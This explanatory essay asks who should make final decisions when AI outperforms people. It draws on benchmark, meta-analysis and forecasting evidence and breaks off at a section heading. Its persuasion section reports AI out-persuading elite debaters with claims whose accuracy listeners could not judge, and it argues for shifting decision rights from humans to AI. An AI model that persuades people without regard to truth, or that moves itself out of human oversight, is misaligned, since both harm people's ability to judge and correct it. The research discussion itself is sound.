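# When AI Outperforms People at a Task: Who Should Decide?

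## What does "superhuman at a task" mean, and why does it affect who decides?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now score higher than skilled people on many measured tasks, of which chess is the oldest familiar example. Usually the system recommends and a person makes the final decision, an arrangement that dates from when the systems were weaker. It needed little defense while the person was the better judge. Once the system is the better judge, a person with the final say can still catch its mistakes but can also overturn its correct answers, and it isn't obvious in advance which will happen more often. Psychologists, engineers, doctors and lawyers have all worked on this problem, sometimes using different terms, and the word "superhuman" causes much of the confusion.

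### Task, measure and baseline

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), a paper on how researchers test AI systems, calls the term "super-human performance" vague. It could mean better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than all of humanity working together. Most people have never learned to read X-rays, so a system that reads them better than the average person may still be useless to a hospital.

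Here, an AI system is superhuman at a task if it scores above a human baseline on a stated measure of that task. This implies nothing about how well it does other tasks. People can check such a claim only if it names the task, the measure and the baseline. The baseline consists of the people the system is compared with and the tools, time and incentives they had.

In an invented example, a tax office has a program that marks returns as sound or faulty, and tests it on 100 old returns whose correct treatment is known. The program gets 86 right. An average auditor working from the return alone gets 80, so the program is superhuman against that baseline. It is not superhuman against the office's best auditor, who gets 91, or against an average auditor who gets 88 with access to last year's return and the office's records. If the office is thinking of giving routine work to the program, the average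 auditor with the usual tools is probably the comparison that matters, since that is who would otherwise do the job.

The measure can also mislead. A count of correct verdicts gives a missed fraud and a false accusation equal weight, but a tax office may consider one worse than the other. A model can also beat people on average while doing worse than them on some tasks. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests launched in 2019, averages results from several tasks into a single score. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recorded a score of 90.3 for DeBERTa, a Microsoft model, against 89.8 for the human baseline, but cautioned readers against concluding that AI had passed people on every task in the set.

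People may also describe the task too broadly. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored at or above human level on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for American lawyers. As *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out, this did not mean that GPT-4 could practise law as well as a lawyer. The exam is informative about people because those who do well on it tend to have the other abilities that legal work needs. There was no good reason to assume that this correlation held for a language model.

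*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined language-understanding benchmarks and concluded that claims of superhuman performance on them were not yet grounded, in part because the tests favoured systems over people or compared the two unfairly. It also made clear that the same evidence could not show that people were ahead. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a comparison with a poor baseline still can't establish which is better.

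Newer guidelines call for the missing details. In *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, a human performance figure alone earns 10 points out of 15, and full marks require an explanation of how the testers obtained it. The guidance also calls for specifying whether the people tested were an average or an expert group. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, developers who use a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. With those facts, a reader can work out which of the tax office's comparisons a headline resembles.

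### Three scores and two kinds of improvement

Suppose the tax office now shows its auditors the program's verdict before they give their own. To find out whether this helps, the office needs three scores on comparable returns: one for the auditors without the program (human alone), one for the program's unedited verdicts (AI alone), and one for the auditors working with the program (the human-AI combination).

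Say the auditors alone get 80 right, the program alone 86, and the auditors with the program 84. The auditors have improved by four returns. This is augmentation: the combination does better than the human alone. But the office could have had 86 by using the program's verdicts unedited. Complementarity requires the combination to beat both the human alone and the AI alone, and here it falls two short. Writing *H*, *A* and *C* for the three scores:

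- augmentation: *C* > *H*
- complementarity: *C* > max(*H*, *A*)

A study that never measures the AI alone can report the gain of four and miss the loss of two.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call complementarity "synergy". They grant that augmentation is sensible to measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But they argue that most people who talk about the promise of human-AI teams mean the stricter standard, synergy, because otherwise one would simply use whichever partner is better.

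Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments that found both outcomes, using the same design, interface and pool of participants across different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%, which is augmentation without complementarity. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but people were much better at classifying birds than at spotting fake reviews.

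In the tax example, the program is wrong on 14 of the 100 returns. Suppose an auditor judging alone would have been right on 6 of these and wrong on the other 8. The 6 are rescue cases, where the AI is wrong and the person, judging alone, is right. Error correlation is the degree to which the person and the AI tend to be wrong on the same cases. The higher it is, the fewer rescue cases there are for a person of given skill to find.

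Suppose the auditors correct the program on 4 of the 6 rescue cases but overturn it on 6 returns where it was right. The combined score is then 86 + 4 − 6 = 84. Accepting a wrong verdict, as the auditors did on the other two rescue cases, is overreliance, which some authors call automation bias. The six bad corrections could have several causes. The auditors might show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting algorithmic advice despite knowing that it is more accurate than their own judgment. Or they might be mistaken about which cases the program tends to get wrong.

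### Why the person had the last word

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Companies also do this. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column in The Straits Times, gives the example of Amazon, which reportedly requires junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. According to the column, the riskier the setting, the more readily people give a human the final say.

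*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the idea to J.C.R. Licklider's 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", which imagined people and computers working in close partnership. People would set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers would do the routine work needed to prepare for a decision.

With a computer of that sort, the division is easy to justify. A person who judges better than the computer can use its good suggestions and discard the bad ones, which then do little harm. The person usually also knew things about the case that nobody had entered into the computer. But this justification depends on the person being able to tell good advice from bad, and we should doubt that ability when the computer has the better judgement.

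Engineers had met the underlying question even earlier. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, asked which jobs in a future air traffic control system should go to people and which to machines. The authors were ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, and their comparison became known as Fitts's list. They thought people were better at:

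- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively, from particular cases to general principles
- exercising judgment

They judged machines better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including calculating), and doing many things at once.

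Fitts and colleagues qualified the list by noting that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) reported that opinion had since reversed on detection, perception and long-term memory, and people now considered machines better than humans at all three. This finding reflects what people believe, not how machines performed in a test, but it shows how quickly such a list becomes outdated.

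The method behind the list has held up better than its entries. The method is to compare people and machines on each function and assign the function to whichever does it better. In 1951 that left judgment with people. For a task on which a machine judges better, the same method would assign judgment to the machine, unless there were some other reason not to. Fitts and colleagues also proposed that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide. This principle supports the same conclusion, although they meant it for dividing work between pilots and ground controllers and did not consider a machine as a candidate.

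### From advising to acting without asking

"The AI decides" can describe quite different arrangements. Fitts and colleagues had already sketched four possible systems, from human control with better displays to full automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) built on earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank to give engineers a finer scale with ten levels.

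| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among the few |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Following the advice or not |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | A veto against the clock |
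| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it chooses to | Whatever it reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The familiar advisory arrangement is at levels 4 and 5. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person does nothing. If an auditor is called away from her desk, the return waits for her at level 5, but at level 6 the program's verdict goes through without her.

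Parasuraman and colleagues also divided work into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The tax program might collect and analyse returns with no human involvement while the choice of verdict stays at level 4. They also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing part of it. For example, an auditor who spends the day approving verdicts has a different job from one who reads returns.

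Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whose work Tong reviews, objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and recommends designs that provide high levels of both. A modern digital camera, for example, senses light and stabilises the image automatically, yet leaves the photographer in close control of the picture. His objection works well for tasks that contain many decisions, since some can be automated and others left to a person. It helps less with a single yes-or-no verdict, because when the program and the auditor reach different verdicts on a tax return, one has to prevail.

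But the level can differ from case to case. A deferral rule lets the system decide some cases itself and sends the others to a person. The tax program might settle simple returns at level 7 and send doubtful ones to an auditor.

### Accuracy, decision rights and responsibility

Arguments about who should decide often mix up three questions. The first is who is more accurate, a factual question that a test with a proper baseline can answer for a given task. The second is who should hold the decision rights, meaning the authority to make, veto or reverse a decision, whoever recommended it. A legislature, an employer or a professional body settles that, and a test score is at most one of its reasons. The third is who is responsible for the outcome, meaning who must explain the decision, compensate for the harm or accept the blame.

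Being right more often doesn't by itself mean that an AI should decide, though this is a common argument, because the measure of accuracy may leave out other things that matter. A taxpayer may care about getting a hearing as well as a correct verdict, and some laws require human oversight however accurate the AI is. Nor must a person make the decision just because a person must answer for the outcome, as another argument holds. Employers routinely answer for staff decisions that no manager ever saw, and a tax office could answer for its program's verdicts in much the same way.

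People can also be held responsible for outcomes they had little real influence over. The Straits Times column recalls that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the system as a whole fails. An auditor who must approve several hundred verdicts a day is in this position. She holds the decision rights, since nothing goes out without her approval, and she may well be blamed for a bad verdict, but she has no time to examine what she signs.

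She lacks oversight, meaning the ability to understand, check, stop or correct what an AI system does. Someone can also have oversight without decision rights. An inspector might have full access to the program's records and the power to switch it off, but never decide a return.

While the auditor was more accurate than any program, the office did not need to separate these questions, because she was the natural answer to all of them. That changes when a program scores 86 and she scores 80. In the example, leaving the final decision with her now means two more wrong verdicts in every hundred returns. The office may still have good reasons to do so, but they would have to be reasons other than accuracy.

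## On which tasks has AI surpassed people, and how sure are the claims?

The tax office in the example had both sides' scores on the same 100 returns, so it knew which side was better and by how much. Few real comparisons are as direct. AI systems have matched or beaten strong human competitors in mathematics, programming, forecasting and written persuasion, mostly since mid-2025, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these results than for others.

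*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of the claims. It gives most weight to results that outsiders graded or audited, on problems that were new to the system, and less to results that developers report about their own products. This weighting is also a sensible way to read the table.

| Task | AI system and date | Human baseline | Result | Main weakness |
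|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Deep Blue, 1997; AlphaGo, 2016 | Garry Kasparov; Lee Sedol | Won 3½–2½; won 4–1 | One opponent each, in a short match |
| Clinical diagnosis | Microsoft's multi-model system, 2025 | 21 generalist doctors | 80–85.5% against 20%, as Margondai and colleagues report | Doctors had no search engine or colleagues; cases were unusually hard |
| Olympiad mathematics | Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | School-age contestants | 35 of 42 points, gold-medal standard | Level with gold medallists, not above them |
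| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None | 98% | No human score to beat |
| Contest programming (ICPC) | OpenAI models, September 2025 | University teams | 12 of 12 problems; best team 11 | Unequal hardware |
| Weather prediction | GenCast, 2024 | None; a physics-based program | Better on 97.2% of measures | No people in the comparison |
| Forecasting world events | Jeffrey Liang's bot, September 2026 | Hundreds of contest entrants | First place | Entrants not necessarily the world's best |
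| Persuasion by text | Several leading models, 2025–26 | Elite debaters; professional canvassers | Moved opinion 4.6 and 5.9 points further | Text only, between strangers |
| Unfamiliar puzzle games (ARC-AGI-3) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About 500 members of the public | 62.7% or 99.9% | Score depends on the software around the model |
| Long software tasks | GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | Time a skilled person needs | About a working week | Only a 50% chance of success |

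### Mathematics, programming and weather

Gemini Deep Think, a Google DeepMind system, scored 35 points on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. This is one of the best-supported results in the table. The olympiad certified the score, the problems were new, and the system read and answered them in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Margondai and colleagues recount that DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points a year earlier, but only with days of computing and after experts translated the problems into a formal language. The 2025 score doesn't show that the system was better than the best contestants, and it is weak evidence of how the system compares with professional mathematicians.

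New problems matter because language models are trained on vast amounts of published text, which may include the questions, or even the answers, from a test that has been online for a while. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence of this for SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real faults in published software. Models could identify the file containing a fault from its description alone far more often for software in the test than for other software, which suggests they had memorised some of the material.

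Tests also contain mistakes. According to the same review, 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general and academic knowledge, have errors in their official answers. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Its corrected edition of June 2026, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, came with an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. When the answer key is wrong, a system can lose marks for a correct answer, so scores from before and after the correction aren't comparable.

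OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's September 2026 model, reports the score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part. No panel of mathematicians appears to have attempted the same problems on the same terms. Very few people could probably solve so many hard problems in so many fields, but that is an untested guess.

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI reported solving all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, one more than the best university team. The problems were new, and there was little room to dispute whether the solutions were correct. But the resources were unequal, because each team of three students shared one computer, while OpenAI could run several models on as much hardware as it liked.

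AI weather models are usually compared with other computer programs rather than with people, although weather prediction is often listed among AI's victories. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) tested Google DeepMind's GenCast against the leading European forecasting system, a program that simulates the physics of the atmosphere. They found GenCast more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The result doesn't show how GenCast compares with a meteorologist who has the output of both programs and knows the local terrain.

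### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in predicting events such as the price of oil or the spread of an outbreak. It was the first win by an AI, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning program in under 150 hours by his own estimate, for a couple of thousand dollars.

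The human entrants shared a prize of $5,000 and are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The contest also lasts only about four months, so it doesn't test predictions over several years. With only about fifty questions, chance matters a good deal. People took the first two places in the previous Cup and an AI system took third, a result that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treated as a tie. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

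Between January and April, Metaculus, which runs the Cup, had held a stricter test in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of leading bots answered the same 99 questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The bots' combined forecast scored 1.25 points below the professionals', with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above, so the difference could easily be chance. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot, although Metaculus warns that individual rankings depend more on luck. The bots may have improved between spring and September, or the professionals may be stronger than the people who enter the Cup, but the two results don't show which.

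The Forecasting Research Institute made a bolder claim in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records at predicting events, and ForecastBench is the institute's running comparison between them and AI systems. Several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. This is the main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

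Another difficulty is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current price with each question it takes from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects their combined opinion. Dominus (2026) checked the results in August and found that 442 entrants had done worse than the price and none, including the superforecasters, had reliably done better. An AI system could match the superforecasters on these questions by copying the price, which takes no forecasting skill.

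### Persuasion, with a serious human baseline

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made an unusual effort to find and motivate good human competitors. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a person.

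Ordinary online workers moved opinion 4.7 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. The best performers from a tournament among 1,154 such workers moved it 7.2 points. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it 8.3 points, and AI did 4.6 points better than they did. The debaters had helped choose the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised for two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them, and had a tool that showed what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this practice, the gap was 4.1 points.

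AI's lead over the ordinary workers had been 8.2 points, about twice its lead over coached debaters. AI won all of these comparisons, but on a task where its lead is smaller, a better human baseline could change the winner.

The result also depended on how much AI wrote and how fast. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). AI's advantage seems to come largely from the amount of information it can supply. It might disappear in a spoken debate with fixed speaking times, which the study didn't test.

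In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over a neutral chat, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But the canvassers were typing to strangers, and most of them had not learned the job that way. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

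This study measured how far people changed their minds, not whether the arguments were true. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from false ones. AI can therefore be superhuman at persuading people to support a policy without being better at judging whether the policy is good. This matters when an AI system has to explain its advice to the person who approves it.

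### How GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that presents each problem, stores the model's notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two very different results for one model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

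A game can take many moves, so a player needs to keep track of what it has learned. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, has a Standard harness that is the same for every company's models. It lets a model write notes and choose which ones to carry forward. A model that leaves out something useful may have to work it out again. With the other harness, the Provider Adapter, the model's hidden reasoning stays available from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

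| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores are the best from each column, and they come from different effort settings. Within each row, where the model and effort setting are the same, changing the harness adds between 36 and 62 points. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

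Mixing the columns produces bad comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large, but the wider gap also includes gains that came from software, not the new model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

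The same problem affects the claim that Astra beat people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's launch page includes a quotation from ARC Prize that gives the 96% figure without naming the harness, and ARC Prize reports no such figure for the Standard harness. The baseline is also modest, because experienced puzzle players might have needed fewer moves than typical members of the public.

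ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Someone deciding whether to give work to Astra needs a score from the software they will use, and changing that software could change whether Astra or a person does the task better, even if the model stays the same.

### How long a task can AI finish?

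METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates AI models by how long the tasks they can complete take human experts, using a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The researchers estimate how long an expert needs for each task in a large set, mostly software work. For each model, they then fit a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of completing the task. The model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the expert times at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

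METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays an account in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

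A 50% horizon of a week means that the model fails half the time on week-long tasks. The measure doesn't include a matching failure rate for people, so it doesn't show that AI is better than people at these tasks. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph with a 50% bar doesn't show anything about reliable performance. The horizon is much shorter at a stricter bar. When METR measured GPT-5 in 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum commenter tdko noted.

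Margondai and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Toby Ord that helps to explain the gap. He found that METR's data fit a simple model in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task, as if the AI ran the same risk of failing in every minute of work. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance *p* of completing a task of length *t* is

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

The length is about 0.32*h* when *p* is 0.8 and about 0.0145*h* when *p* is 0.99. If this held for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the model would complete 13-hour tasks 80% of the time, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes. Both lengths may be overestimates, because GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, while the formula predicts about a third.

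The horizons are uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, at about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to new tasks and new testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

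Critics also doubt the human side of the comparison. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, says that METR timed the tasks on a very small and biased sample of its peers, and that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score them and they involve no coordination. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmark implies. The trend still holds despite these criticisms, since the same method has recorded rapid progress from one model to the next, but they make it risky to read a horizon as the length of job that one could safely hand over.

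### Better than experts at one task, worse than most people at another

A high score on one task, such as GPT-4's on the bar exam, is a poor guide to an AI system's other abilities. The same model can outperform experts on one task and fail at another that people find easier, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier.

On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, the reported rate of full completion was 20.6% in June 2026, almost a year after an AI system reached the gold-medal standard in mathematics. OpenAI has since claimed record results in computer use for Astra, so that figure is probably out of date. Such work is harder than it looks, perhaps partly because small errors accumulate. If a task takes 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 92% of the time, it will complete the whole task only about 19% of the time.

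The newest evidence, from METR's November update, includes tasks that require judgment because they have no clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but it is harder to apply where success takes years to confirm or people disagree about what counts as success.

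Forecasting has a similar division. Most contest questions ask whether something will happen. A conditional question asks how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts consulted in late 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, though nobody had yet measured the difference properly. A government choosing between policies mostly needs answers to conditional questions, so a win in the Metaculus Cup is limited evidence that it should rely on the winner.

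On the same task, AI can outperform people when time or money is limited and fall behind when there is more of it. In a comparison on AI research problems that Margondai and colleagues cite, the best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, people scored twice as high as the agents. METR found a similar pattern in 2026 when it compared spending instead of time on a project to speed up the training of a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI gave better value on small budgets and people did on larger ones. The crossover was at no more than $3,300 for the six models tested, but the newest models were not among them and could change that figure.

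Before the tax office relies on its program's lead over the auditors, it should test the program with the software the office will use and at the level of reliability the work requires. It might also test simple and complicated returns separately, since the program could do better than the auditors on one kind and worse on the other.

The comparison also goes out of date quickly. Margondai and colleagues found that where AI overtook experts, it repeatedly went from well below them to level or better in one to two years. The forecasting bots closed most of a 20-point gap in less than a year. If the office tested its program once and then left the auditors in charge, they could soon be overruling a system that had become better than they were. The office needs to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model or the software around it. It also needs to do so when the returns change, for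 instance after a new tax law, because the program's old advantage may not carry over.

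## Does adding a person improve an AI that is already better?

Suppose the tax office has repeated its test and the program is still more accurate than the auditors. In the invented figures, giving the auditors the final say reduced the number of correct verdicts from 86 to 84. More than a hundred published experiments allow the same comparison. On average, when the AI was stronger, people who worked with it did much better than people working alone, but worse than the AI alone.

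### The average over 106 experiments

Most of what we know comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, published by Vaccaro and colleagues in October 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release from the authors' own university, it was the first large meta-analysis on the subject. The authors searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126 papers. They kept the 74 that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the combination. These papers described 106 experiments, which produced 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions or measures.

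The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed or quality. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If auditors' scores typically vary by about 8 returns, the office's loss of two returns is a *g* of about −0.25. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

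The table gives the average *g* for the combination against three baselines. A minus sign means that the combination did worse.

| Results included | Effect sizes | Against the better of the two | Against the human alone | Against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 | +0.30 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 | −0.53 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 | +2.20 |
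| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 | +0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 | +1.07 |

Overall, the human-AI combination outperformed the human alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is clear augmentation. It did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), so there was no complementarity.

Across all 370 results, the combination scored 0.30 above the AI alone, with an interval that just includes zero, so the experimenters should not necessarily have always used the AI alone. The loss appears only when the combination is compared with whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better at that particular task. Avoiding it requires knowing which one that is.

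When the AI was better than the person, the loss was more than twice as large, at −0.54. When the person was better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. The largest improvement over the person alone, 0.74, also came when the AI was better. Studies that don't measure the AI alone will therefore tend to report their largest gains in cases where adding the person makes the result worse than the AI's alone.

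The hotel reviews and bird images described earlier fit this pattern. Adding people lowered the AI's score on the reviews, where the AI was stronger, but people and AI together beat either alone on the birds, where people were stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and exactly when overrides help is a separate mathematical question.

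The authors also separated decision tasks, in which people chose among options or gave a number, from creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended such as a text. Decision tasks showed a loss of 0.27. Creation tasks showed a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance (−0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The authors think creation tasks suit a partnership because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI.

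The gain in creation tasks may have come from having the stronger partner in charge, and have little to do with creation as such. In those tasks, the combination beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the human alone by only 0.52, which implies that the AI was usually the weaker partner. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each factor separately, so we can't tell from their figures whether this explanation is right. If it is, the gain should shrink as AI gets better at writing and drawing.

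### How far the result applies

Because a person had the last word in nearly all of these systems, the meta-analysis is mainly a test of that one arrangement. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance:

- Physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback to an AI, which then made the assessment. The combination was right 93% of the time, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
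- An AI classified the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person, and passed on the rest. The combination scored 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- An AI wrote summaries and people edited them. The combination scored 5.5 out of 7, against 5.8 for people alone and 4.7 for the AI.

Researchers almost never properly test whether adding a person improves an AI that is already better. In two of these three experiments the AI was better, and the combination still beat it. But the average effect across all three was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it would be unwise to conclude much from them.

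Results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in the main result reflects real differences between experiments, and 2% reflects chance in who took part. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat both the person and the AI working alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. Even where the AI was stronger than the person, some combinations probably improved on it. If the true effects in those cases follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, a little under a third of them are gains. The average loss of 0.54 gives the tax office good reason to expect a loss, but its own test could easily come out differently.

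The AI systems were old, and in 65 of the 370 results researchers had only simulated the AI. The average rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. The authors call this a potential sign of progress, but it may only reflect a change in tasks. Between 2020 and 2022, the combination's lead over the human alone changed little, while its result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to +0.82, which suggests that the AI had less of an advantage on the tasks used in the later experiments.

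There was some evidence of publication bias in the comparison with the human alone. Journals may prefer studies in which AI helps, so the true figure could be below 0.64. There was no such evidence for the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone, and removing any single experiment or paper barely changed that result.

Two often-proposed remedies, having the AI explain its output and displaying its confidence, made no significant difference. The average was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. Using experts instead of non-experts didn't help on average either, as the figure was −0.23 for both.

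### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

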